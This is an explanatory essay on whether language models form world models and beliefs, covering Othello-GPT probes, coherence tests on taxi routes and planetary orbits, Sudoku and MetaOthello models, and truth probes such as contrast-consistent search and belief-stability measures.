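Othello is a two-player game on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The moves so far determine the position, but working it out is laborious because one disc can change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. Each move was one token, naming the square where the player put the disc, and the model learned only to predict the next move. Its training data didn't include the rules, pictures of the board or information about which squares are neighbours. One version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and another from about 112,000 championship games. The first version's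 top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time and the second's 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when they retrained the model without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, a quarter of all possible games.

To test whether the model represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict the contents of each square from the model's activations. Linear probes, which can only weight and add up the activations, got at least 20% of squares wrong in every layer. A more flexible probe got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

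The linear probes had failed because they sorted squares into "black", "white" and "empty". *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that Othello-GPT instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent. Since the players alternate, the same internal pattern stands for a black disc on one turn and a white disc on the next. Linear probes that sorted squares into "mine", "yours" and "empty" were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for those that used "black", "white" and "empty". A probe can therefore fail because researchers chose the wrong categories, so its failure is weak evidence that a model lacks a representation.

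Herrmann and Levinstein require that a model use a representation for it to count as a belief, and finding a representation doesn't show that the model uses it. Li and colleagues tested this by adjusting the activations until their probe decoded a board with one disc flipped, then checking whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. Nanda and colleagues ran the same test by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer. Without these edits, the predictions averaged 2.7 errors for the altered board, counting both illegal moves and missing legal ones. Li's method reduced this to 0.12 and Nanda's to 0.10. Li's edits also worked for boards that no legal game can produce. The model's predictions therefore depend on its representation of the board.

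The result holds for other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board from all of them with up to 99% accuracy. The models had learned similar features of the board, which is a small example of the convergence that Huh and colleagues propose.

Researchers disagree more about how the model works out the board. A group that tried to reverse-engineer Othello-GPT in 2024 concluded that it probably relies on many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, though they couldn't rule out that it also has a single compact method. Such rules could be right in nearly every ordinary game and still fail in unusual positions. Nanda and colleagues also found signs of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the model had often worked out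 the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable, perhaps because it may not need the whole board when few squares are empty.

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT gives to all illegal moves. This total rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58. Li and colleagues' error rate of 0.01% is much lower because it counts only the most probable move.

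A patchwork is not necessarily a poor method, however. A network with eight layers cannot replay 60 moves one after another, so it has to check many conditions at once. Both accounts also allow the model to have and use a representation of the board. They differ on whether that representation stays reliable outside ordinary play, which requires a different kind of test.

### When two histories lead to the same state

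*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) bases its tests on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a classic result in formal language theory. Two histories lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are allowed after both. For example, two taxis that reach the same corner by different routes can make the same journeys from there. If two histories lead to the same state, a model that allows a continuation after one but rejects it after the other is incoherent, however often its next step is legal.

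A simple game shows why a model's legal next steps are weak evidence that it tracks the state of its world. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

They therefore ran two tests. For the compression test, they took two histories that lead to the same state, sampled up to 30 continuations that the model allows after one, and checked whether it also allows them after the other. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives every step a probability above 1%, and one mismatch counts as a failure. For the distinction test, they took histories that lead to different states and looked for continuations that are legal after only one of them. Recall is the share of these continuations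 that the model also allows after that history but not the other.

Vafa and colleagues trained three models on taxi journeys through Manhattan, using a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers also tested Li and colleagues' two Othello models. In another test, they replaced some of the taxi and Othello models' moves with random legal ones, like a driver meeting a detour, and counted how often each model still completed a valid route or game.

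| Training data | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid, no detours | Valid, 1% detours | Valid, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Manhattan, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 100% | 66% | 5% |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 100% | 99% | 97% |

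*Results from Vafa and colleagues. A perfect model scores 1 on both tests.*

In most studies of coherence, accuracy and coherence rise together. The Manhattan models, however, are equally accurate on the usual measure, but their compression scores range from 0.05 to 0.50, so accuracy can't explain the differences in compression.

Some of the low scores are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. A model that predicted shortest routes perfectly would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead away from the destination, which lowers its distinction recall. This doesn't explain the compression failures, because the shortest route onward from a corner is the same however the taxi got there. The compression score also depends on the choice of a 1% threshold. For the random-walk model, it was 0.16 with a threshold of 10% and 0.99 with a threshold of one in a million, but at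 the lowest threshold the model no longer distinguished most pairs of different states.

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. It contained streets that pointed in impossible directions and passed over other streets. Occasional errors could not produce this map, because when the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's error rate, the reconstruction was much closer to Manhattan.

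The two Othello models have the same design and size, so their differences come from the data. The random games were more varied than the championship games, and there were about 180 times as many of them, but the Manhattan results suggest that variety matters more than quantity. The model trained on routes with traffic had ten times as many training sequences as the one trained on plain shortest routes, and 1.5 billion parameters rather than 89 million, but its compression score was no better. Shortest routes contain few examples of what happens after an odd turn, while random walks contain many.

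### What a model learns from a few examples

A model could contain a good map and still not use it for a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when the evidence fits both. If a model has learned the states of a world, it should apply a label it learns for one history to every other history that leads to the same state.

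The researchers take a model already trained to predict sequences and invent a small task by giving every state a random label, 0 or 1. They train the model further on 100 labelled histories, record its predictions for other histories, and repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. Two measures summarise the results:

R-IB = P(same prediction | two histories in the same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | two histories in different states)

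The simplest world they used is a line of positions. A walker starts at position 1 and can move left (L), move right (R) or stay, without leaving the line. On a line of three positions, the histories R and RRL both end at position 2, and RR ends at position 3. The table shows both measures for three idealised learners.

| Predictions depend on | R and RRL agree | R and RR agree | RRL and RR agree | R-IB | D-IB |
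|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | always | half the time | half the time | 1 | 0.5 |
| Last move only | half the time | always | half the time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing (constant answer) | always | always | always | 1 | 0 |

A learner that tracks position perfectly has a D-IB of 0.5, because random labels give two different positions the same label half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The learner that follows only the last move then scores 0 on the first measure and 0.5 on the second. The learner that always gives the same answer still scores 1 on the first measure, so the two measures are only useful together.

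Real models did well on short lines and worse as the lines got longer. On a line of five positions, a transformer, the network design behind most language models, scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction was always legal. An older design called an LSTM scored 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62. An untrained copy scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the same tasks, so learning to predict Othello moves did not make the model generalise according to the state of the board.

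### States that allow the same next moves

The five-position line suggests an explanation. On a line of three positions, the legal moves identify the position, because the walker can't move left from 1 or right from 3 but can make any move from 2. On a line of five, positions 2, 3 and 4 all allow every move, so a model can predict the legal next moves perfectly without telling these positions apart. Vafa and colleagues call a grouping of the true states by their legal next moves a next-token coarsening.

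They checked for it by computing D-IB separately for pairs of different boards that allow the same next moves and pairs that allow different ones. The Othello transformer scored 0.46 on the first kind and 0.63 on the second, so it separated boards less well when they had the same legal moves. The gap went the same way in all five network designs they tested, on both Othello and the line. They also trained models to output the whole board. The models often got some squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

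In other tests, the pretrained models clearly benefited from what they had learned about the board. Vafa and colleagues also trained them on meaningful questions, such as whether black or white has more discs. The transformer that had learned to predict moves answered this correctly 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained on the question from scratch. Assigning a random label to each board is also a harsh test for a model that represents the board square by square, because it would naturally extend a label to boards that differ by one disc, which lowers its D-IB. The probe is good evidence that the models don't treat boards as indivisible states, but weaker evidence that they have no usable representation of the board.

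Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain why models learn anything about squares that don't affect the next move. They describe three ways training can improve a representation at a given position in the sequence. The representation may help predict the next token directly. It may help predict later tokens, because the network looks back at earlier positions when it predicts them, which they call pre-caching. Or it may come from a calculation that was useful at other positions, because the network applies the same parameters at every position, which they call circuit sharing.

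They retrained Othello models and measured how much each of these contributed. For squares that affect the legal moves, the direct contribution was clearly positive. For the other squares, it was indistinguishable from zero, but the two indirect contributions were positive. Linear probes accordingly read these squares less accurately, though still better than chance. This fits Vafa and colleagues' finding that the models tend to merge boards with the same legal moves, but not completely.

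The next-token objective therefore rewards a full picture of the world only indirectly. A larger model has more room to store details that don't matter immediately, but whatever its size, training rewards it for learning them only when later tokens in the data depend on them.

### Planets without gravity

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and the planet:

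F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. We can also use Newton's law to calculate things that we can't get from Kepler's ellipses, such as the strength of the pull.

Researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means that the predictions account for all the variation. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on a planet, and these predictions were poor even for our own solar system. A program that searches for formulas fitted a law to the model's force predictions for five random samples of solar systems, and found a different false law each time. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. When the researchers gave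 a simple learner the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same search recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

These formulas show that the network's predictions don't follow an inverse-square law, but not that the network contains five laws of gravity. The search builds formulas from sines, exponentials and other pieces, so inaccurate predictions of any kind would probably give a different odd formula for each sample.

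Another possible objection is that a light planet's mass hardly affects its path, so no model could work out the force from the path alone. To reduce this problem, Vafa and colleagues included two true force values from every tested system in the training data. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the model still didn't recover Newton's law.

In an appendix, they ran a smaller version on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 450 positions of a planet together with ten "outcomes", which were the true force values, and had to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. In the printed example, multiplying two of the outcomes by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 both times, as an inverse-square law requires. The prompt said that the planet was orbiting the sun but not that the outcomes were forces, so the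 models had to recognise that the law applied. The test used only five solar systems per model and didn't vary model size, so it can't show how scale affects the results, but it does show that knowing a law from text doesn't guarantee using it.

### Position, memory and the law a model finds

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model failed because of how it was set up. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. A network starts with a random vector for every token, so neighbouring bins are at first no more alike than distant ones, and the network has to learn which are close together. Liu and colleagues found that, in the trained model, the best linear fit from token vectors to coordinates had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. The network therefore couldn't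 measure distance accurately, which it needed to do to compute the force.

In a simplified one-dimensional version, they measured how this error in the spatial map changes with the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the data cuts the error by more than half, and doubling the number of bins multiplies the error by about 2.5. Lengthening the token vectors helped only up to about eight numbers. At the size of the original experiment, the gains from more data shrank, and longer vectors hardly helped.

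Liu and colleagues then gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to its inputs during training, so it would learn to recover from its own small errors. The law it found now depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, they recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity, so the network can find the next position by calculating how gravity bends the path. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow it.

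The network that used 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Better prediction therefore favoured Kepler's description over Newton's, contrary to the hope that a model will find the true causes if it predicts well enough. But this is evidence about internal representations, and Liu and colleagues did not repeat the test in which the model had to learn forces from a few examples. All their planets also orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on distance. They found Newton's representation because they knew that his law needs only two positions and restricted the network to two.

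### Conflicting rules in one model

The Othello games all follow the same rules, unlike ordinary text, which comes from people who disagree. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on equal mixtures of two games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost trapped discs. In another, it removes the trapped discs. A third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

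The models represented the board in largely the same way across games. Vectors that changed a disc on the model's internal board in one game worked almost as well in the other. For the scrambled variant, the two sets of vectors matched almost exactly after a rotation (similarity of 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors), so the model had learned the same structure under different names.

Many opening sequences are legal in both the normal game and the variant with fewer flips, but lead to different boards. The model mostly used one representation for both games and kept separate information about the squares where the boards were likely to differ. A small group of components in the middle layers determined which rules applied. By altering these components, Chawla and colleagues could change which game's moves the model favoured. Of the probability the model gave to moves legal in only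 one of the games, 48% initially went to moves from the normal game. They could raise this share to 68% or cut it to 1%.

The variant with disappearing discs gave a different result, because the rules in use soon become clear in random games. Out of 20 million random games of this variant, only about 19 would still fit the normal rules after ten moves. On sequences that fit both sets of rules, the model settled on the normal game early. Probes were about 99% accurate for the normal board and only 67% accurate for the variant's board.

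A language model could handle disagreement in its training text similarly, with one shared map of Australia and a small mechanism that selects whether to imitate an atlas or a careless forum post. Its contradictory answers would then come from the choice of source rather than from inconsistent beliefs. MetaOthello doesn't show that language models work this way. Its games have equal shares of the training data, and its conflicts are between two clear sets of rules, whereas text mixes many sources in unequal amounts.

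A model's structured world model need not match how people picture the problem. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained a transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5% of new ones. Probes for the digit in each cell were only 80% accurate, while probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or 3-by-3 box were perfect in the middle layers. When they altered this row, column and box information to make a digit look already placed, the model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases.

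By the same-continuations principle, this representation loses very little. Which digits can go in an empty cell depends only on which digits its row, column and box already contain, not on their exact positions. Unlike the merged boards in Othello, the representation keeps what the model needs for every later step as well as the next one. If Kniazev and Fijalkow had tested only for the contents of individual cells, they could have concluded that the model represented the puzzle only moderately well.

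### Size, data and ordinary text

These experiments provide little evidence about scale, because few of them vary it. Othello-GPT, MetaOthello and the Sudoku model were each trained at a single size. Yuan and Søgaard's seven models differ in design and original training as well as size. For Manhattan, the researchers trained models of 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters but reported only the best one for each dataset, so their results can't isolate the effect of size. The type of data had much larger effects, and one model with 1.5 billion parameters still scored only 0.05 on compression. Liu and colleagues varied the length of the token vectors and the amount of data, and the amount of data mattered far more.

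Vafa and colleagues' 2024 logic puzzle comes closest to a comparison of different-sized models trained on ordinary text. In the puzzle, three people sit in three seats, and each clue rules out some arrangements. If two sets of clues leave the same arrangements possible, they lead to the same state, so a model should accept the same further statements after both.

| Model | Puzzles solved | Compression | Distinction recall |
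|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 85% | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 98% | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5, 72 billion | 88% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 1.5, 110 billion | 98% | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83% | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 0.21 | 0.56 |

*Results from Vafa and colleagues, with standard errors of about 0.04.*

The larger Llama model was much better at telling different states apart, but its gain on compression was within the margin of error. The larger Qwen model improved on compression but not at telling states apart. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored lower on compression than GPT-3.5. These models are from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do better.

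The compression score makes these models look less coherent than they are on any single statement, because it used five further statements for each state and counted a single disagreement as failure. If the five were independent, GPT-4's score of 0.21 would mean that it gave matching verdicts on about 73% of statements, since 0.73⁵ is about 0.21. The best Qwen score would mean about 88%. These rates are still low for models that solved at least 98% of the puzzles, so the test detects incoherence that puzzle accuracy doesn't show.

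Some of the mechanisms also appear in models trained on text. Rofin and colleagues trained tiny models on children's stories and blocked the signal by which later words shape earlier representations. The models still learned simple grammar but predicted the stories much worse, with a loss of 3.29 instead of 2.53. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, the internal features with the most influence on later tokens, relative to the next one, were often related to code and other formal text. Language models therefore learn things that the next word doesn't require, at least where later text depends on them.

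How far these failures carry over to language models depends on the training text. Writing about Manhattan may include routes, distances, neighbourhoods and mistakes, which gives a model more varied evidence about the city than a list of shortest routes does. Obscure subjects may appear in only a few stock sentences, so the text about them is narrow, like the championship games. If variety matters as much for text as it does for Othello and Manhattan, a language model's beliefs should be most coherent about subjects that people discuss in many different ways, and a larger model trained on the same narrow text about a subject may remain as fragile as a small one.

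## Reading beliefs from a model's internal activations

The probes on Othello-GPT recovered a board that researchers could check square by square. Truth probes apply the same method to statements in ordinary language. They could measure a model's beliefs without relying on how it phrases its answers or how post-training shaped those answers. Early results suggested that larger models represent truth in a more general way. Later studies support part of that claim, but their results depend heavily on the layer, the subject and how the probe is built.

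### How to build a truth probe

Researchers begin with statements that they have labelled true or false. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used 1,594 sentences like "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. They ran each one through an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, which has 32 layers. Each layer produces 4,096 numbers, called activations, for every token. The researchers recorded the activations at the final full stop. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that point, so only the last token can reflect the whole sentence.

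After subtracting the average activation, the probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total, z, into a probability:

p(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If a layer produced only two numbers and the weights were 1.5 and 0.5, an activation of (2, −1) would give z = 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and a probability of 0.92. An activation of (−2, 1) would give z = −2.5 and a probability of 0.08. Training adjusts the weights, but not the language model, until true statements get high probabilities and false ones get low probabilities. The weights define a direction, which researchers call a truth direction, in the space of possible activations.

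A probe with thousands of weights can separate a thousand sentences by picking up accidental patterns, so researchers test it on sentences it hasn't seen, preferably about other subjects. Many report the AUROC, which here is the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also checked that the probe's success depends on the model's trained parameters. They trained four types of probe on statements about animals, using both the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and a copy with random parameters. The AUROC was 1.0 with the real model and between 0.50 and 0.58 with the random one.

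### Searching for truth without labels

Labels carry over the mistakes of whoever wrote them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by using the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no". It subtracts the average activation of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for the "no" versions, so that the final word alone shouldn't distinguish them. It then trains a probe to give the two versions probabilities p₁ and p₂ that minimise

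loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises indecision, because a probe that always output 0.5 would otherwise have zero loss. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, the method was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for favouring one option, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Only one of the five models, GPT-J, was built to predict the next token, as today's chatbots are. On GPT-J the method reached only 61.7%, against 56.0% for the model's own answers. The method doesn't identify which of its two groups is "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever assignment scored higher, which makes 50% the lowest possible score.

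Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, using plain statements and their negations. The probes reached a loss close to zero but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. Some had simply learned which sentences contained a negation. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that after the method removes the difference between "yes" and "no", the most prominent difference left in the activations may not correspond to knowledge.

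Training pushes the probe's two probabilities to add up to 1, so a sum of 1 is not evidence that the model's beliefs are coherent. The probabilities also aren't the model's credences, because moving them from 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.99 and 0.01 would cut the probe's loss from 0.16 to almost nothing, however confident the model actually is.

### Why negation breaks probes

Probes trained with labels can also fail on negated sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes generally did well on positive statements, but five of the six they tested on negated statements did worse than chance. Adding negated statements about companies to the training data did not fix the problem for negated scientific facts, even though the training data also included the positive versions of those facts.

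Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggest in *The Geometry of Truth* that a model may represent both whether a statement is true and how closely the things it mentions are associated, as Paris is with France. For statements about which country a city is in, one internal number might be +1 if the statement is true and −1 if it is false, and another might be +1 if the city and country are closely associated and −1 if they aren't.

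| Statement | Truth | Association | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Paris is in Australia | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Paris is not in Australia | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | +1 | 0 |

A probe can rank the first two statements correctly using either truth or association. If it uses association alone, it gets every negated statement wrong, and its AUROC on those statements is 0. If it weights truth and association equally, it can't separate the negated statements, and its AUROC on them is 0.5. Only a probe that gives more weight to truth than to association ranks all four statements correctly.

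This explanation also suggests training probes on both kinds of sentence. Association is unrelated to truth across all four statements, so it would not help such a probe separate true statements from false ones. Marks and Tegmark found that adding the negated sentences about cities to the training data improved their probes on other subjects, mainly on negated statements about Spanish vocabulary.

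### Larger models and later layers

Marks and Tegmark compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used statements simple enough that the models very probably knew the answers, so any difference between the models is less likely to come from knowledge alone. They plotted the activations for sentences such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". In the smallest model, the sentences clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The 13-billion model separated true sentences from false ones, but the direction that separated them for "larger than" was the opposite of the direction for "smaller than". In the 70-billion model, one direction separated true from false for both. In the two larger models, probes trained on these number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary.

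For six topics, including animals, cities and inventors, Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Parameters | Successes, base model | Successes, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 | 13 billion | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
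| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

*Results from Bao and colleagues.*

The threshold is low, since a topic with an AUROC of 0.51 counts as much as one with 1.0. On the association account, though, it marks the point at which the probe starts to rely on truth more than on association. Size made a difference within both generations, but generation also mattered, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 matched the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

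All four types of probe gave similar results on the stronger models. Bao and colleagues conclude that the earlier failures on negation came from the language models and not from the probes, and that weaker models don't represent truth consistently.

Another possible explanation is the layer they read. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe at every layer of the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. From layer 4 on, the probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, they had an AUROC near zero on negated statements, meaning they ranked false ones above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. At layer 7, a direction that reverses with negation, like association in the example, accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, while a general direction that ignores negation accounted for about 10%. The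 two were equal at layer 12, and from about layer 16 the general direction explained more.

Bao and colleagues probed each model at a single layer, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their spread. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, this was layer 12 or 13, midway through the changeover that Poulis and colleagues observed. A probe a few layers later might have succeeded on all six topics. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression in their 13-billion-parameter model, where the directions for positive and negated statements about cities were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned. Part of the apparent effect of model size may therefore come from the choice of layer. Repeating the negation test at every layer of every model would separate the two effects.

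### Whether a belief survives alongside the others

A probe that reads one statement at a time can't show how well a model's beliefs fit together. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tried to measure this in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They started from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's definition of a stable belief, which is one that remains probable enough given anything the believer doesn't reject, and turned it into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a model gives the same high probability to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but doesn't reject "Oslo is in Sweden". Its belief about Oslo is less stable than its belief about Paris.

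They began with a probe that sorts statements into true, false and neither. The examples of "neither" were about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". If "true" is the most probable label, the statement counts as a belief of the model. If "neither" is, the model has suspended judgement. The model rejects only the statements that the probe labels false. A second probe reads sentences of the form "Given x, B" to estimate the probability of a belief B once the model takes x into account. Then

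stability of B = share of the other statements x that the model doesn't reject for which P(B given x) > t

The threshold t is the probability of the model's least probable belief. Suppose t is 0.58, and there are four statements besides "Oslo is in Norway" that the model doesn't reject. If the probability that Oslo is in Norway is 0.95, 0.90, 0.74 and 0.41 given each of these statements, it exceeds t in three cases out of four, so the belief's stability is 0.75. For statements about cities, the smallest model had 632 beliefs and 1,217 statements it didn't reject. Pairing each belief with every other one of these statements gives 632 × 1,216 = 768,512 pairs.

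Dies and colleagues measured the stability of beliefs in 12 post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The typical model had an average stability of 0.88 for beliefs about the locations of cities, 0.74 for the meanings of words and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. A belief's probability explained less than half of the variation in its stability. The same beliefs tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, but the wording could be the cause, since every model read the same sentences.

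They then tested whether the probabilities were coherent. For example, "Given x, B" can be true only if B is true, so it can't be more probable than B. At most 0.21% of the pairs obeyed all the rules of this kind exactly, but the violations were mostly small. To make a pair coherent, its nine probabilities typically had to change by 0.015 for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for words. A change of 0.05 on this measure could mean that all nine are off by 5 percentage points or that only one is off, by 15. The test covers one pair at a time, so it can't show that a model's beliefs are coherent as a whole.

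To test whether stability affects behaviour, Dies and colleagues paired beliefs that had nearly equal probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then pushed back three times with messages such as "I'm not convinced. Can you think it over one more time?" They measured movement as the average size of the change, from one turn to the next, in the probability of the model's first answer. If that probability goes from 0.95 to 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80, the movement is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3, or about 0.08.

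The less stable belief moved more in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. If stability made no difference, we would expect about 18, though the 36 results aren't independent because the models answered the same questions. The differences were small, typically 0.01 to 0.03. The margin of error included zero in 24 combinations, and in one other the more stable belief clearly moved more. Movement also includes cases where a model became surer of its answer, so it doesn't measure how often a model gives in.

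Stability had no consistent relation to the number of parameters or layers. Some of the smallest models had less stable beliefs about cities and medicines than larger models in the same family, but this pattern didn't hold in every family and was almost absent for words. Post-training had a more consistent effect. Beliefs shared by a base model and its post-trained version were more stable in the post-trained version in 28 of 36 comparisons.

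This result counts against the idea that beliefs become firmer with scale, but the threshold makes it less conclusive. A single borderline belief sets the threshold for all of a model's other beliefs. For statements about medicines, the threshold was 0.357 for the 7-billion-parameter Mistral and 0.500 for the 24-billion-parameter one. A belief whose probability fell to 0.45 would still count as a belief in the smaller model but not in the larger one. The threshold could therefore hide a real gain in stability.

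The training labels for "Given x, B" also make it unclear what the score means. They copy the label of B unless x is false, and ignore whether x is relevant to B. A perfect probe would therefore give every true belief a stability of 1, unless the model had failed to reject some falsehood. Most of the statements about cities also concern different cities, and learning where Surat is shouldn't change beliefs about Oslo. Much of the instability may come from unrelated text disturbing the activations or the probe. That would still be a weakness in the model if the disturbance also affects its answers, but it is different from holding conflicting beliefs.

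### What a probe may be measuring instead

A probe learns whatever best predicts its labels, which may not be truth. It could instead learn how probable the text is, since true sentences tend to be more common than false ones. To test this, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on text that was neither true nor false and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes worked on the vocabulary statements, where truth and probability nearly match. They did worse than chance on negated statements, because a model gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the sentence false. The probes trained on truth must therefore detect more than how probable the text is.

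It is harder to rule out that a probe detects common opinion instead of the model's own beliefs. Marks and Tegmark, and Bao and colleagues, accept that their probes might do this, because they trained them on undisputed facts. Testing the probes on popular misconceptions would help only partly. If a probe marked "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" as true, it could be detecting common opinion, or the model could believe the misconception. Training models from scratch on invented facts, some of them widely repeated but false, would give a clearer answer. The three-way probes of Dies and colleagues have a similar problem with the "neither" label, since made-up names such as "Norminsk" may let the probe detect strange words instead of suspended judgement. Real but obscure towns would be a better test.

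A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Researchers check this by editing activations, as they did with the Othello boards. Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 two vocabulary statements labelled true or false, followed by a third for the model to label. They then shifted the third statement's activations along the probe's direction, far enough to turn an average false statement into an average true one, and recorded the gap between the probabilities of "TRUE" and "FALSE":

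effect = (gap after the shift − gap before) / (usual gap for true statements − usual gap for false ones)

If the gap is normally −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and the shift moves a false statement's gap to +0.4, the effect is 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. A score of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means it made the model label false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally labels true ones.

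| Direction | 13 billion: false to true | 13 billion: true to false | 70 billion: false to true | 70 billion: true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and their negations, trained weights | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

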